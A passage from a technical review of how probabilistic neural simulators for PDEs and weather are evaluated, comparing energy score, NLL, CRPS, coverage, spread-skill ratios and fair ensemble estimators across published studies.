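Four later studies introduce ways to give a learned simulator a predictive distribution, and none reports all three measures for the same fields. Lorenzon and Regazzoni test Optimal Transport Dropout, which learns how to vary the masks on a network's internal units. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the errors of a frozen operator. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* presents a network that learns part of its spread from held-out data. In *GenUQ*, Yen, Jones and Patel (2025) use a hyper-network, a small network that turns random noise into some of a larger network's weights.

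| Method | Energy score | NLL | Coverage | Measure used to fit the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Transport Dropout | Yes, point by point | Only for tabular data | Yes | Energy score |
| Gaussian process on errors | Yes | Yes, point by point | No | NLL |
| Calibration-aware training | No | Yes | As a calibration error | NLL on held-out data |
| Hyper-network | As an energy distance | No | Only in plots | Energy score |

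Every paper fitted its own method's spread with a measure that it also used to compare that method with others. This is legitimate when the test data are separate, but it gives the new method an advantage if its rivals were fitted in another way.

### When accuracy determines the energy score

Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues compared seven methods on five problems with varying shapes. They used an operator called Transolver and, in most cases, five random seeds. In one problem, the networks train on 500 cars and then predict air pressure at 3,500 points on a car's surface. The table gives results for six of the methods.

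| Method | Relative error of the mean | Energy score | NLL | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 7.7% | 195 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Gaussian process on errors | 8.5% | 224 | 2.8 | 29 |
| Noise added to the input | 8.6% | 225 | 13.4 | 51 |
| Ordinary dropout | 9.0% | 268 | 17.2 | 68 |
| Laplace | 8.6% | 271 | 33.6 | 73 |
| Energy-score dropout | 13.8% | 337 | 5.0 | 51 |

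The energy score ranks these methods in almost the same order as the accuracy of their mean predictions. The Gaussian process and the method that adds noise to the input have nearly the same energy score, although the NLL and the interval score show that the noise method's uncertainty estimates are much worse. Energy-score dropout comes last on the energy score because its predictions are inaccurate, but third on the NLL because its spread reflects that inaccuracy better than ordinary dropout's does.

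On all five problems, the dropout network trained on the energy score has a worse energy score than ordinary dropout. Bülte and colleagues found the opposite in most of their comparisons. One likely reason is that Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 for both networks, while Bülte and colleagues tuned the rate for each. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues did, however, use validation data to choose the main setting of the Laplace approximation, and they stopped fitting their Gaussian process when its validation NLL was lowest. They also kept its variance above a fixed minimum for numerical stability, which also guards against the collapse seen in the shallow-water forecasts. The Gaussian process has a good NLL, but the comparison is weak evidence of how good dropout could be, because dropout was not tuned.

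The measures mostly agree on flow through a pipe, where the five separately trained networks come first and ordinary dropout second on the energy score, the NLL, the CRPS and the interval score. The separately trained networks have the best energy score on all five problems, but the Gaussian process has a better NLL on two of them, the car and an airfoil.

The study doesn't report coverage, so a reader can't tell how often its intervals miss the true value. An interval score of 51 could come from wide intervals or from narrow ones that often miss. The reported NLL also leaves out correlations between points, even though a Gaussian process can model them.

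### Training on the energy score can worsen coverage

Lorenzon and Regazzoni predicted Ginzburg–Landau fields on a 64 by 64 grid, with 204 fields for training and 52 for testing. They treated every grid point as a separate observation, so their energy score is in effect a CRPS and doesn't test correlation between points. Their method's 95% intervals contain 94.9% of outcomes, while ordinary dropout's contain 92.7%. At the 50% and 75% levels, ordinary dropout's coverage is slightly closer to nominal. Judged by coverage alone, the new method would seem only modestly better, but its 95% intervals are 58% narrower and the root-mean-square error of its mean is 26% smaller.

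Another experiment used half the training fields and three random seeds to separate the effect of the training score from that of the learned masks. Coverage error here is the gap between coverage and the nominal level, averaged over several levels.

| Network | Mean absolute error | Energy score | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 0.123 | 0.089 | 3.8 points |
| Dropout trained on the energy score | 0.108 | 0.081 | 16.6 points |
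| Optimal Transport Dropout | 0.066 | 0.046 | 3.3 points |

Training dropout on the energy score improved that score by 8% but made the coverage error more than four times as large. The energy score improved because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss in calibration. The absolute error fell by 12%, more than the energy score did, so the spread matched the remaining errors less well. Optimal Transport Dropout has about half the energy score of ordinary dropout but almost the same coverage error, because coverage does not measure how accurate the predictions are.

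Good average coverage also hides a failure on the hardest of the 16 individually listed test fields. This field has the largest parameter value in the data set, so the network was trained only on smaller values. Its mean error is 0.165, nearly twice the average standard deviation of 0.087. On the next hardest field, the two are nearly equal.

Lorenzon and Regazzoni measured the NLL on 11 tabular data sets. Their method supplies only samples, so they used a Gaussian kernel density estimate and chose its settings on validation data. On a thermography data set, their NLL of 0.18 is the best of 12 methods. Yet the average coverage error over the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels is 64 percentage points, which implies that the intervals contained only about 15% of outcomes on average. The two results probably describe different distributions, because the intervals come from the samples themselves,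 while the kernels can make the density much wider. Lorenzon and Regazzoni acknowledge that this NLL depends on the density estimate and treat it as a complementary measure.

### When NLL and calibration error rank in reverse

The study of calibration-aware training varied the share of each field that the network could observe. It compared the new method with dropout at a fixed rate of 0.1 and with three separately trained networks. The author deliberately left the dropout rate untuned because the aim was a method that needs no manual tuning. The table gives two of the four settings.

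| Share observed | Method | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Calibration-aware | −0.65 | 0.002 |
| 60% | Dropout | −0.77 | 0.037 |
| 60% | Three networks | −0.89 | 0.049 |
| 100% | Calibration-aware | −3.38 | 0.061 |
| 100% | Dropout | −1.73 | 0.370 |
| 100% | Three networks | −3.56 | 0.294 |

With 60% of the field observed, ranking the methods by NLL gives exactly the reverse of their order by calibration error. Their calibration differs little there, so more accurate or sharper predictions can easily outweigh the differences. With the whole field observed, the three networks have the best NLL, even though their calibration error of 0.294 is nearly five times that of the new method.

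Such a large error can occur alongside a good NLL if the intervals are too wide. A Gaussian forecast with three times the right standard deviation has an average gap of about 0.29 between coverage and nominal level, and so does one with a third of the right standard deviation. Compared with a forecast that has the right standard deviation, the first raises the NLL by 0.65 and the second raises it by 2.9. The three networks were therefore probably underconfident, and an energy score or an average interval width would have helped confirm this.

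### Operators that are themselves random

Yen and colleagues study a different situation, in which the operator itself is random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The operator in their first experiment applies a nonlinear function with a random offset and then takes a derivative. They trained and tested on 2,048 pairs of functions. Because they know the true operator, they can draw many correct outputs for one input and compare their distribution directly with the forecast distribution, using the energy distance, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

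The hyper-network of Yen and colleagues has an energy distance of 0.002, followed by 0.027 for a variational method with independent Gaussian noise at each point. The variational method's samples are jagged, although the true outputs are smooth. It nevertheless has a lower energy distance than a normalising flow (0.12), a likelihood-based model whose samples are smooth. This is consistent with the energy score's weak response to missing correlation, though Yen and colleagues also report that the flow was hard to optimise. A Gaussian model with a full covariance matrix did far worse, at 78. Dropout trained on the energy score reached only 0.20, so training on that score can't by itself explain the hyper-network's success.

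Yen and colleagues leave out the NLL because their method has no density, although three of the methods they compare it with have one. They plot 95% intervals for a test function but don't report how many outcomes fall inside them. On a random version of the Poisson equation, they again report only energy distances, 0.08 for the hyper-network and 0.26 for the variational method. These results are good evidence that the hyper-network's distributions are closer to the truth overall, but not that its intervals have the stated coverage.

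Their last experiment predicts where a porous steel sample will break. They draw up to 256 predictions per sample and report the accuracy of the best one, which rises from 63% with one draw to 93% with 256. The deterministic network reaches 64%. Scoring only the best draw rewards spread without penalising wrong draws. Random guesses would also score higher with more draws, so the increase doesn't test calibration.

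## Spatial structure and long rollouts in weather and fluid simulators

Weather centres and companies mostly train and evaluate their learned simulators on the CRPS averaged over grid cells, which does not depend on how the cells vary together. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced this approach at ECMWF, and the resulting model beat the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in forecasts of up to about two weeks. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's FGN, which was trained on the same score. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia model whose training adds a term for spatial structure.

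The reasons are partly practical. The CRPS needs no density, and two members are enough to estimate it. The network also produces each forecast step in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model needs many. FGN makes a 15-day forecast eight times as fast as GenCast, an earlier diffusion model, although FGN is larger and takes twice as many steps. The CRPS also suits many users, since those who want tomorrow's temperature in one town need only the distribution in one cell. The obvious alternative is the energy score of the whole field, but with so many cells it hardly responds to spread in the wrong places or to short-range correlation.

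### What the average over cells leaves out

Bonev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a perfect ensemble whose values are shuffled among its members, separately in each cell. Every cell keeps the same set of values, so the average CRPS stays at its best possible level, but no member looks like weather any more.

In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) consider an example where the outcome and the ensemble members are sine waves of amplitude 1 with random phases. At any one point, the value is the sine of a random angle, whatever the wavelength. The expected CRPS is therefore 4/π², about 0.41, whether or not the predicted wavelength is correct.

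The same thing happened in a real model, AIFS-CRPS. One version was trained on the ordinary loss and another on a loss that scores large and small scales separately. The two had nearly identical CRPS values throughout 2019, but their power spectra, which give the amount of variation at each wavelength, differed. The ordinary version had too much small-scale variation, most clearly in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which is normally a very smooth field.

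Evaluators often add a second score to check spatial structure. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses the CRPS for average performance and the energy score for the spatial structure of the forecasts, although the energy score is a weak check of spatial structure on large fields.

### How the models obtain coherent fields

For each member at each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers that rescale the signals inside the network in the same way at every location. One step has 87 million output values but only 32 random degrees of freedom, so the network cannot perturb neighbouring cells independently. Alet and colleagues suspect that, under this constraint, the easiest way to do well in every cell is to learn how the cells vary together, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. Some humidity fields also show faint honeycomb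 patterns that match the network's internal mesh, possibly because 32 numbers constrain the fields too tightly. With so few random numbers, the forecast for a single step also has no joint density, so a joint NLL is impossible without added noise.

FourCastNet 3 relies more on its loss. It writes each field as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere, and adds the CRPS of each coefficient to the CRPS of each cell. Shuffling members cell by cell changes the coefficients, so the added term penalizes it. The input noise is also correlated in space and time. Bonev and colleagues report that the variation at each scale in 15-day forecasts was within about 20% of that in the reanalysis. The two terms together still don't determine the full distribution, because each evaluates one number at a time.

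AIFS-CRPS originally used noise that varied from place to place. To suppress spurious detail, it predicted the change relative to a low-resolution version of the current state. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) reports that the version now in service uses the loss that scores each scale separately.

### Scoring each scale separately

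The multi-scale loss uses a smoothing operator D to split a field z into a large-scale part, Dz, and a small-scale remainder, z − Dz. The loss applies the CRPS to each part and adds the results. Further smoothing operators can divide the field into more parts.

To see why this helps, suppose that all distributions are Gaussian and that small scales contribute 0.1% of the variance in each cell. A forecast with ten times the correct small-scale variance then has a total variance only 0.9% too high, which raises the expected CRPS by about 0.0005%. If the loss scores the two scales separately, the same error raises the expected loss by 1.6%, or by about 13% if the small scales also get ten times the weight.

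### The ECMWF comparison of training scores

Lang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the success of learned weather models depends on the CRPS. They trained the AIFS-CRPS architecture on three scores, at a resolution of about one degree, and compared eight-member ensembles for 2022. The scores were the CRPS with a correction for the small number of members, the energy score of the whole field, and a local version of the energy score that they call the graph energy score.

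For the local version, they connected each grid point n to its 16 nearest neighbours and defined a distance that uses only that neighbourhood:

‖v‖ₙ = √(average of v_j² over n and its neighbours j).

The score at n is then

E‖X − y‖ₙ − ½E‖X − X′‖ₙ,

and averaging over all points, weighted by area, gives the graph energy score. Because a neighbourhood has so few cells, this score is much more sensitive to misplaced spread than the energy score of the whole field.

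On its own, the local score is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose three cells in a row are independent, each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each neighbourhood contains only two adjacent cells. A forecast that makes the third cell a copy of the first and leaves the second independent gives both neighbourhoods the right distribution. It therefore gets the best possible local score, even though it is wrong about how the first and third cells vary together. Only the true distribution minimises the energy score of the whole field, so adding any positive multiple of that score to the local score makes the sum strictly proper. Lang and colleagues added it with a weight of 0.1, but they scored each variable separately, so none of their losses constrains how wind and pressure vary together.

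Lang and colleagues found that the three networks had similar skill, with no noticeable difference outside the tropics. In the tropics, the network trained on the local score did best, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. Evaluating the networks with the energy score led to the same conclusions, so the network trained on that score had no advantage even then.

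They then trained smaller networks with twelve loss designs and compared the power spectra of the forecast changes with those of the reanalysis.

| Loss | Designs | Small-scale variation |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS or global energy score of the unfiltered field | 2 | Poorly constrained |
| Scores applied to separate scales, some with extra terms for differences between neighbours | 6 | Much more realistic |
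| CRPS plus a score on spectral coefficients | 2 | Improved, but less than with separate scales |
| The same, with weights for wavelengths and variables | 2 | Very similar to separate scales |

Although the global energy score is strictly proper for the whole field, it had no apparent advantage over the CRPS. Weighting mattered at least as much as how a loss separated the scales, which fits the calculation above. Lang and colleagues estimated the weights roughly from the data and didn't tune them. Some designs overcorrected, leaving too little small-scale variation in the first forecast steps. Lang and colleagues caution that larger networks or longer training might reduce the differences.

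### The spread-skill ratio and the rank histogram

Weather forecasters seldom report the coverage of 95% intervals. They usually check calibration with the spread-skill ratio, which compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. The spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance, and the "skill" is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. For M members,

spread-skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / skill.

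The first factor corrects for sampling error in the mean of the M ensemble members. If the outcome and the members are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean is σ²(1 + 1/M). A ratio below 1 indicates too little spread, and a ratio above 1 indicates too much.

If the errors are Gaussian and equally large everywhere, the 95% intervals of a large ensemble with ratio r contain a fraction 2Φ(1.96r) − 1 of outcomes. Coverage is then 88% for a ratio of 0.8 and 98% for a ratio of 1.2. Without those assumptions, the ratio can be very misleading, because it averages the variance over all cells and cases before comparing it with the error. The earlier forecast with variances of 0.1 and 1.9 has a ratio of exactly 1 but average coverage of 73%. The shallow-water network whose intervals missed 97% of outcomes would also have had a ratio close to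 1.

A rank histogram shows how often the outcome takes each rank among the ensemble members, and is the ensemble version of a PIT histogram. An ensemble of 50 members has 51 possible ranks, and if it is calibrated, each occurs equally often. The outcome then lies outside the ensemble in 2 of 51 cases, so the range from the lowest member to the highest is a 96% interval. The coverage of the interval between any two members is the fraction of outcomes in the bars between them. A rank histogram therefore contains much more information about coverage than the spread-skill ratio, although errors from different regions can still offset one another.

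### Calibration over a rollout

A network that is calibrated for one step can be badly overconfident after many. Suppose the network's error in each six-hour step has a standard deviation of 1, and the network adds independent noise of the same size at every step. Suppose also that 10% of the error variance comes from an error that repeats at every step of a forecast, such as a storm track that is always slightly too far north. If errors simply accumulate, the forecast's spread after n steps is √n, while the typical error is √(0.9n + 0.1n²).

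| Lead time | Steps | Spread-skill ratio | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 1 day | 4 | 0.88 | 91% |
| 3 days | 12 | 0.69 | 82% |
| 7 days | 28 | 0.52 | 69% |
| 15 days | 60 | 0.38 | 54% |

Among the shallow-water networks, the coverage of energy-score dropout fell even faster, from 98% after one hour to 49% after ten.

Errors in weather forecasts eventually stop growing. At long lead times the starting state no longer matters, and both the forecast and the outcome are practically random draws from the climatology. A network that reproduces the climatology then has a ratio near 1, even if its spread was wrong earlier in the rollout. This probably explains the pattern that Bonev and colleagues found in 50-member forecasts for 2020. FourCastNet 3 had slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours and then too little, before its rank histogram gradually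 flattened. A flat histogram at 15 days is therefore weak evidence that the model handles growing errors correctly.

Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, compared three ways of generating an ensemble within one framework, ATLAS. One version used a diffusion model, and another used stochastic interpolants, a related method that follows a random path from the current state to the predicted change. The third was trained directly on the CRPS with a spectral term. The researchers evaluated 56-member forecasts from 28 starting dates in 2020, with GenCast as a reference.

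| Version | Compared with GenCast | Time per six-hour step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | Better for about the first week | 94 s |
| Diffusion | Similar, but worse for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface | 88 s |
| CRPS | Worse for two days, better at around 8–10 days | 3.3 s |

The CRPS version had too little spread compared with the others, while GenCast often had too much at longer lead times. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that, during training, the part of the CRPS that rewards spread gives a weaker signal than the part that penalizes error. But the CRPS can favour too little spread even when training succeeds. In the earlier porous-media example, the single standard deviation with the best CRPS gives a spread-skill ratio of only 0.84.

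Models trained on the CRPS don't always have too little spread. Alet and colleagues report that FGN's spread-to-error ratio was close to 1 at all lead times. FGN combines four separately trained networks, and each ensemble member uses the same network throughout its rollout. Differences between the networks therefore persist from step to step, as a model's repeated errors do, and this may help keep the spread in line with the error. FGN's final training stages also used rollouts of up to eight steps, while ATLAS wasn't trained on rollouts. FourCastNet 3 was trained on rollouts of the same length and still had too little spread for part of the forecast, so rollout training alone may not be enough.

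### Adding spread to existing fluid simulators

Fluid simulators are often deterministic and take a lot of computation to retrain. In *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators*, Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) made existing ones probabilistic by adding a noise input like FGN's and training them further on the CRPS. The layers added for the noise start with very small weights, so the network at first behaves almost as it did before. For comparison, they also trained the same networks further on their original deterministic loss, using the same amount of computation.

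Three network families were tested on convection in a fluid heated from below, a gas with shock waves (the Euler equations), and layers of fluid sliding past each other (shear flow). Each probabilistic forecast had 16 members. The table gives medians over test trajectories, with scores averaged over rollouts of 100 or 200 steps. The last column gives the coverage implied by the ratio under the Gaussian formula above, so it is only a rough guide.

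| Network | Flow | CRPS, deterministic | CRPS, probabilistic | Spread-skill ratio | Implied 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | Convection | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 92% |
| Walrus | Euler | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Walrus | Shear | 0.0045 | 0.0031 | 0.84 | 90% |
| Lola | Convection | 0.101 | 0.055 | 0.96 | 94% |
| Lola | Euler | 0.045 | 0.028 | 1.10 | 97% |
| Lola | Shear | 0.0076 | 0.0059 | 0.61 | 77% |
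| Poseidon | Convection | 0.095 | 0.071 | 1.62 | 99.8% |
| Poseidon | Euler | 0.131 | 0.088 | 1.12 | 97% |
| Poseidon | Shear | 0.0074 | 0.0059 | 0.98 | 94% |

The CRPS improved in every case, and the energy score improved by similar percentages. Part of the CRPS improvement was to be expected, because for Gaussian errors, adding the right spread to an unchanged prediction lowers the CRPS by 29%. Six of the nine CRPS improvements are larger than that, so the predictions themselves probably improved too. The error of the ensemble mean did fall by up to 30% in the Walrus and Lola families. Diaconu and colleagues also fine-tuned four copies of a deterministic network, combined them, and concluded that most of the gain came from the CRPS training rather than from using an ensemble.

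Calibration was much less consistent. Diaconu and colleagues attribute Poseidon's excess spread to its input, a single time step that leaves the flow's recent history unknown. They link Lola's insufficient spread to its compressed internal representation of the flow. They also caution that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast. Poseidon's result for shear flow supports this, because its ratio is the closest to 1 of all nine even though its samples tended to become unstable in the more complex flows.

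These ratios are averages over whole rollouts, so too much spread early on can offset too little later. A user who needs a forecast at a particular time should check the ratio at that lead time.

### Scoring quantities derived from the field

A simulator can score better on a common error measure but predict the behaviour of the flow less well. Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, compared deterministic neural operators on measured flow around an aircraft wing section. They measured the errors in velocity and in fluctuation energy, which is half the average squared deviation of the velocity from its mean over time. A convolutional neural operator had a lower velocity error than their reference network (0.102 against 0.121) but a higher error in fluctuation energy (0.653 against 0.533). It again had the lower velocity error and the higher fluctuation-energy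 error in a second set of time windows from the same experiments.

They also shrank the reference network's predicted fluctuations by a few percent. This slightly reduced both errors, but the total fluctuation energy fell from 82% of the measured value to 76%. They chose the amount of shrinkage on the same data, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on new flows. Weakening uncertain fluctuations often reduces the average error because a fluctuation in the wrong place counts twice, once where it is and once where it should be. These are deterministic errors, and a proper score of a full ensemble doesn't reward such smoothing in expectation. But as the ECMWF experiments show, a pointwise CRPS can also leave flow statistics largely unconstrained.

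The remedy is to score the statistic itself by applying the CRPS to its values for the outcome and for every member. The score is proper because a forecast with the true distribution of fields also has the true distribution of any statistic computed from them. Computing the statistic for each member before averaging is important because the ensemble mean is smoother than any member, so its energy and spectrum are wrong even when the forecast is perfect.

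For the earlier 64 by 64 field with correlated cells, a forecast that treats the cells as independent has almost the best possible energy score. But its CRPS for the field average is 31% too high, because its standard deviation for that average is only about a ninth of the true value.

Alet and colleagues scored FGN in this way on averages and maxima over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across. They also scored wind speed, which depends on two predicted wind components, and the difference between two geopotential fields (roughly, the thickness of a layer of air).

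| Quantity | FGN's average CRPS improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Values in single cells | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed | 4.8% |
| Geopotential difference | 7.8% |

More accurate predictions in each cell could explain much of the improvement in the other rows. But FGN's advantage over GenCast grew for regional averages, where it should have shrunk sharply if FGN's fields were much less coherent than GenCast's. This is good evidence that FGN learned realistic spatial structure, although its loss never measured that structure.

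*EnScale* (2025), a study of networks that add fine detail to coarse climate simulations, reports two spectral distances. One compares the spectra of individual samples with the target, and the other measures systematic differences in the average spectrum. Neither can replace scoring the field, because a power spectrum records the strength of each wave but not its position. Shifting each of the waves that make up a sharp weather front by a random amount leaves the spectrum unchanged but destroys the front. The CRPS of regional maxima, which *EnScale* also reports, can detect some of these errors.

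## How many test cases and samples the measures need

Most of the calculations so far used expected values, which assume unlimited data. A real test has n test cases, M ensemble members for each case and d cells in each field. If M is too small, the ordinary estimators of the scores are biased and intervals taken from the ensemble are too narrow, however many test cases there are. The averages are also uncertain when n is too small. Adding cells reduces that uncertainty much less than adding the same number of independent samples would, because errors within a field tend to be correlated.

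### The bias of a finite ensemble

The ordinary estimator of the energy score replaces both expectations with averages over the members x₁, …, x_M:

(1/M) Σ ‖x_i − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖.

The first sum has the right expected value. The double sum has M² terms, but M of them are distances from a member to itself, which are zero. If Δ is the expected distance between two independent draws, the estimator subtracts (M − 1)Δ/(2M) on average instead of Δ/2, so its expected value is too high by Δ/(2M). Dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M² removes the bias and gives the fair estimator.

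For a perfect forecast, the energy score is Δ/2, so the ordinary estimate is too high by a fraction 1/M. That is 50% with two members, 10% with ten and 1% with 100.

*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports ordinary energy scores because its authors knew of no fair version for several variables, and the scores kept improving up to 256 samples. The fair correction also works for whole fields, since its derivation requires only that a point is at distance zero from itself. The ordinary score of a perfect forecast falls by 5.5% between 16 and 256 samples, although the forecast distribution stays the same. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair estimators for both the CRPS and the energy score, so ensembles of different sizes can be compared.

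### The spread that each estimator rewards

The bias matters more because it varies between forecasts. Δ grows with the forecast's spread, so the ordinary estimator penalizes spread. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro) gives an example in which an event has probability ¼ and the ensemble has one member, which either predicts the event or doesn't. If the member predicts the event with probability ¼, its expected Brier score is 3/8. If it never predicts the event, its expected score is ¼, which is better. Ferro therefore calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members are independent draws from the same distribution as the outcome.

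The ordinary CRPS has the same flaw. Suppose the outcome is standard Gaussian and the members are Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation σ. The expected ordinary score is

√(2(1 + σ²)/π) − cσ/√π, with c = (M − 1)/M,

and it is lowest at σ² = c²/(2 − c²). The best σ is 0.83 for ten members and 0.38 for two. A network trained this way with two members would learn 95% intervals that contain only 54% of outcomes. The formula also holds for the energy score of a Gaussian field if σ scales the whole field.

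The NLL of a Gaussian fitted to M ensemble members is lower on average when the members are somewhat too spread out, because the extra spread reduces the penalty when the fitted variance happens to be too small. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) derive this bias in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*. Their formula implies that the expected NLL is lowest when the distribution the members are drawn from has (M − 1)/(M − 3) times the true variance.

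| Members | Best σ, ordinary CRPS | Best σ, fitted Gaussian NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | – |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Their fair version multiplies the squared-error term by (M − 3)/(M − 1) and subtracts a constant that depends only on M. It needs at least four members and is exact only if they are Gaussian.

Correcting the NLL for ensemble size can change a ranking. Siegert and colleagues took 30 years of seasonal forecasts of European summer temperature from an ECMWF model and drew smaller ensembles from its 51 members. An ensemble of 29 temperatures from other years scored better than ten members of the physical model under the ordinary NLL, but the physical model scored better at every ensemble size under the fair NLL.

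Whether to correct a score for ensemble size depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. Siegert and colleagues advise against it if users will always receive a Gaussian fitted to the same number of members, because the fitting error is then part of the forecast. Similarly, an ordinary score suits a deep ensemble whose five networks are the final product, while a fair score estimates what an unlimited number of such networks would achieve.

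Fair estimators also assume that the members are independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies corrections that adjust each member using the mean of the whole ensemble, which makes the members depend on one another. Tuning such a correction to the fair CRPS adds spread even to a perfectly calibrated ensemble. By Roberts's formulas, the spread-skill ratio rises from 1 to 1.24 with ten members and to 2.4 with three. A network that exchanges information between members can have the same problem. Roberts avoids it with a network that processes each member separately. On weekly temperature forecasts, this network maintained or improved calibration whether it was trained with three members or nine.

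### Almost-fair scores

The fair CRPS is awkward to train on with few members. *AIFS-CRPS* points out that if all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which presents a model of the upper ocean and sea ice, works through the case of two members. If they lie on opposite sides of the outcome, the score is zero at any distance. For an outcome of 10, members at 9 and 11 score zero, and so do members at 0 and 500. If both lie on the same side, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member, so members at 12 and 500 score 2, and the training step does nothing to move the farther one.

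The fair score still favours the right distribution on average, because when the spread is too wide, both samples in a pair often fall on the same side of the outcome, and they are then farther from it. But many individual training steps provide little information, and low-precision arithmetic can make the degenerate case more common.

The ECMWF team's compromise, the almost-fair CRPS, is a weighted average with weight α on the fair score and 1 − α on the ordinary one. With their choice of α = 0.95, the members at 0 and 500 score 6.25, and those at 9 and 11 score 0.025. However, the almost-fair score slightly favors too little spread. In the Gaussian example, the best σ is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four. The team trained their high-resolution model with two members and their low-resolution model with four.

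This problem affects the energy score of a whole field less. With two members, the fair version of the score is zero only if the outcome lies exactly on the line segment between them, which practically never happens in thousands of dimensions. Lang and colleagues trained on the fair energy score without the compromise.

### Intervals from a small ensemble

With a perfect ensemble, the outcome is equally likely to take each of the M + 1 possible ranks, so the range of the members contains it with probability

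(M − 1)/(M + 1).

Eight members, as in the ECMWF comparison of training scores, reach only 78%. A 95% interval requires 39 members.

If we assume a Gaussian, we can get wider intervals from fewer members by taking the ensemble mean plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations. These intervals are also too narrow, because the mean and standard deviation are estimates. The table gives the average coverage for a perfect Gaussian ensemble.

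| Members | Range of the members | Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 64% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% |
| 39 | 95% | 94% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

Even with 100 members, coverage depends on how the quantiles are calculated. The usual linear interpolation between ranked members puts the 2.5% quantile between the third and fourth lowest, and for a calibrated ensemble the resulting 95% interval covers about 93% of outcomes. Measuring 93% coverage this way is therefore not evidence of overconfidence.

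### Counting fields instead of cells

If each of n fields gave one independent check of a 95% interval, the standard error of the measured coverage would be √(0.95 × 0.05/n), or 1.5 percentage points for 200 fields. If all 4,096 cells in each field were independent, it would be 0.02 points. The actual standard error is usually between these two values. For a perfect forecast of the earlier Gaussian field with correlation e^(−r/4), each field is equivalent to roughly 300 independent checks, so the standard error is about 0.09 points.

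The standard error of coverage is usually larger than this for learned simulators, because a difficult input makes misses more likely in all of its cells. The equal-width intervals contain almost 100% of outcomes for smooth porous media and 90% for rough ones. The number of rough media in a random sample of 200 varies, and this variation alone gives the overall coverage a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, however fine the grid.

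A simple remedy is to compute the coverage of each field separately and divide the standard deviation of these n values by √n. The time steps of one rollout belong together in the same way. (The held-out cases that set conformal intervals add a sampling error of their own.)

Lorenzon and Regazzoni's coverage figures for two methods, 94.9% and 92.7%, came from 52 test fields. If each field gave only one check, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, more than the 2.2-point gap between the figures. The gap may still be real, because each field surely gives more than one check and both methods were tested on the same fields, but the two averages alone aren't enough to tell.

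Calibration errors that average absolute gaps are positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecast. With 200 independent checks, such a forecast has an expected absolute gap between coverage and nominal level of 2.2 percentage points, averaged over all levels. Laajil and colleagues allow for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated forecast and showing its calibration error next to the measured ones.

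### Testing a difference between scores

Two simulators should be compared on the same test cases, since some cases are harder than others for any simulator. The Diebold–Mariano test relies on this pairing because it uses the difference between the two simulators' scores in each case.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases needed. The table compares the ideal and overconfident forecasts from the earlier example with one Gaussian variable, and gives the approximate number of cases at which the expected difference equals two standard errors. For coverage, the difference is from the nominal 95%.

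| Measure | Expected difference | Standard deviation per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.13 | 32 |
| NLL | 0.81 | 2.1 | 28 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 28 points | 47 points | 12 |

If the two forecasts were scored on separate sets of cases, detecting the difference in CRPS would take more than 800 cases in each set. The NLL difference is 18 times as large as the CRPS difference, but it is hardly easier to detect because it also varies far more from case to case.

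The simplest version of the test assumes that the differences are independent, but forecasts that start on successive days share much of the same weather, so their differences are correlated. If the correlation between successive differences is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the true standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence. The Diebold–Mariano test can correct for the correlation if the series is long enough to estimate it. The test also treats the average as approximately Gaussian, which is unsafe for the NLL when a few near-zero variances dominate the average. An evaluator who tests many variables and lead times should expect some differences to look significant by chance.

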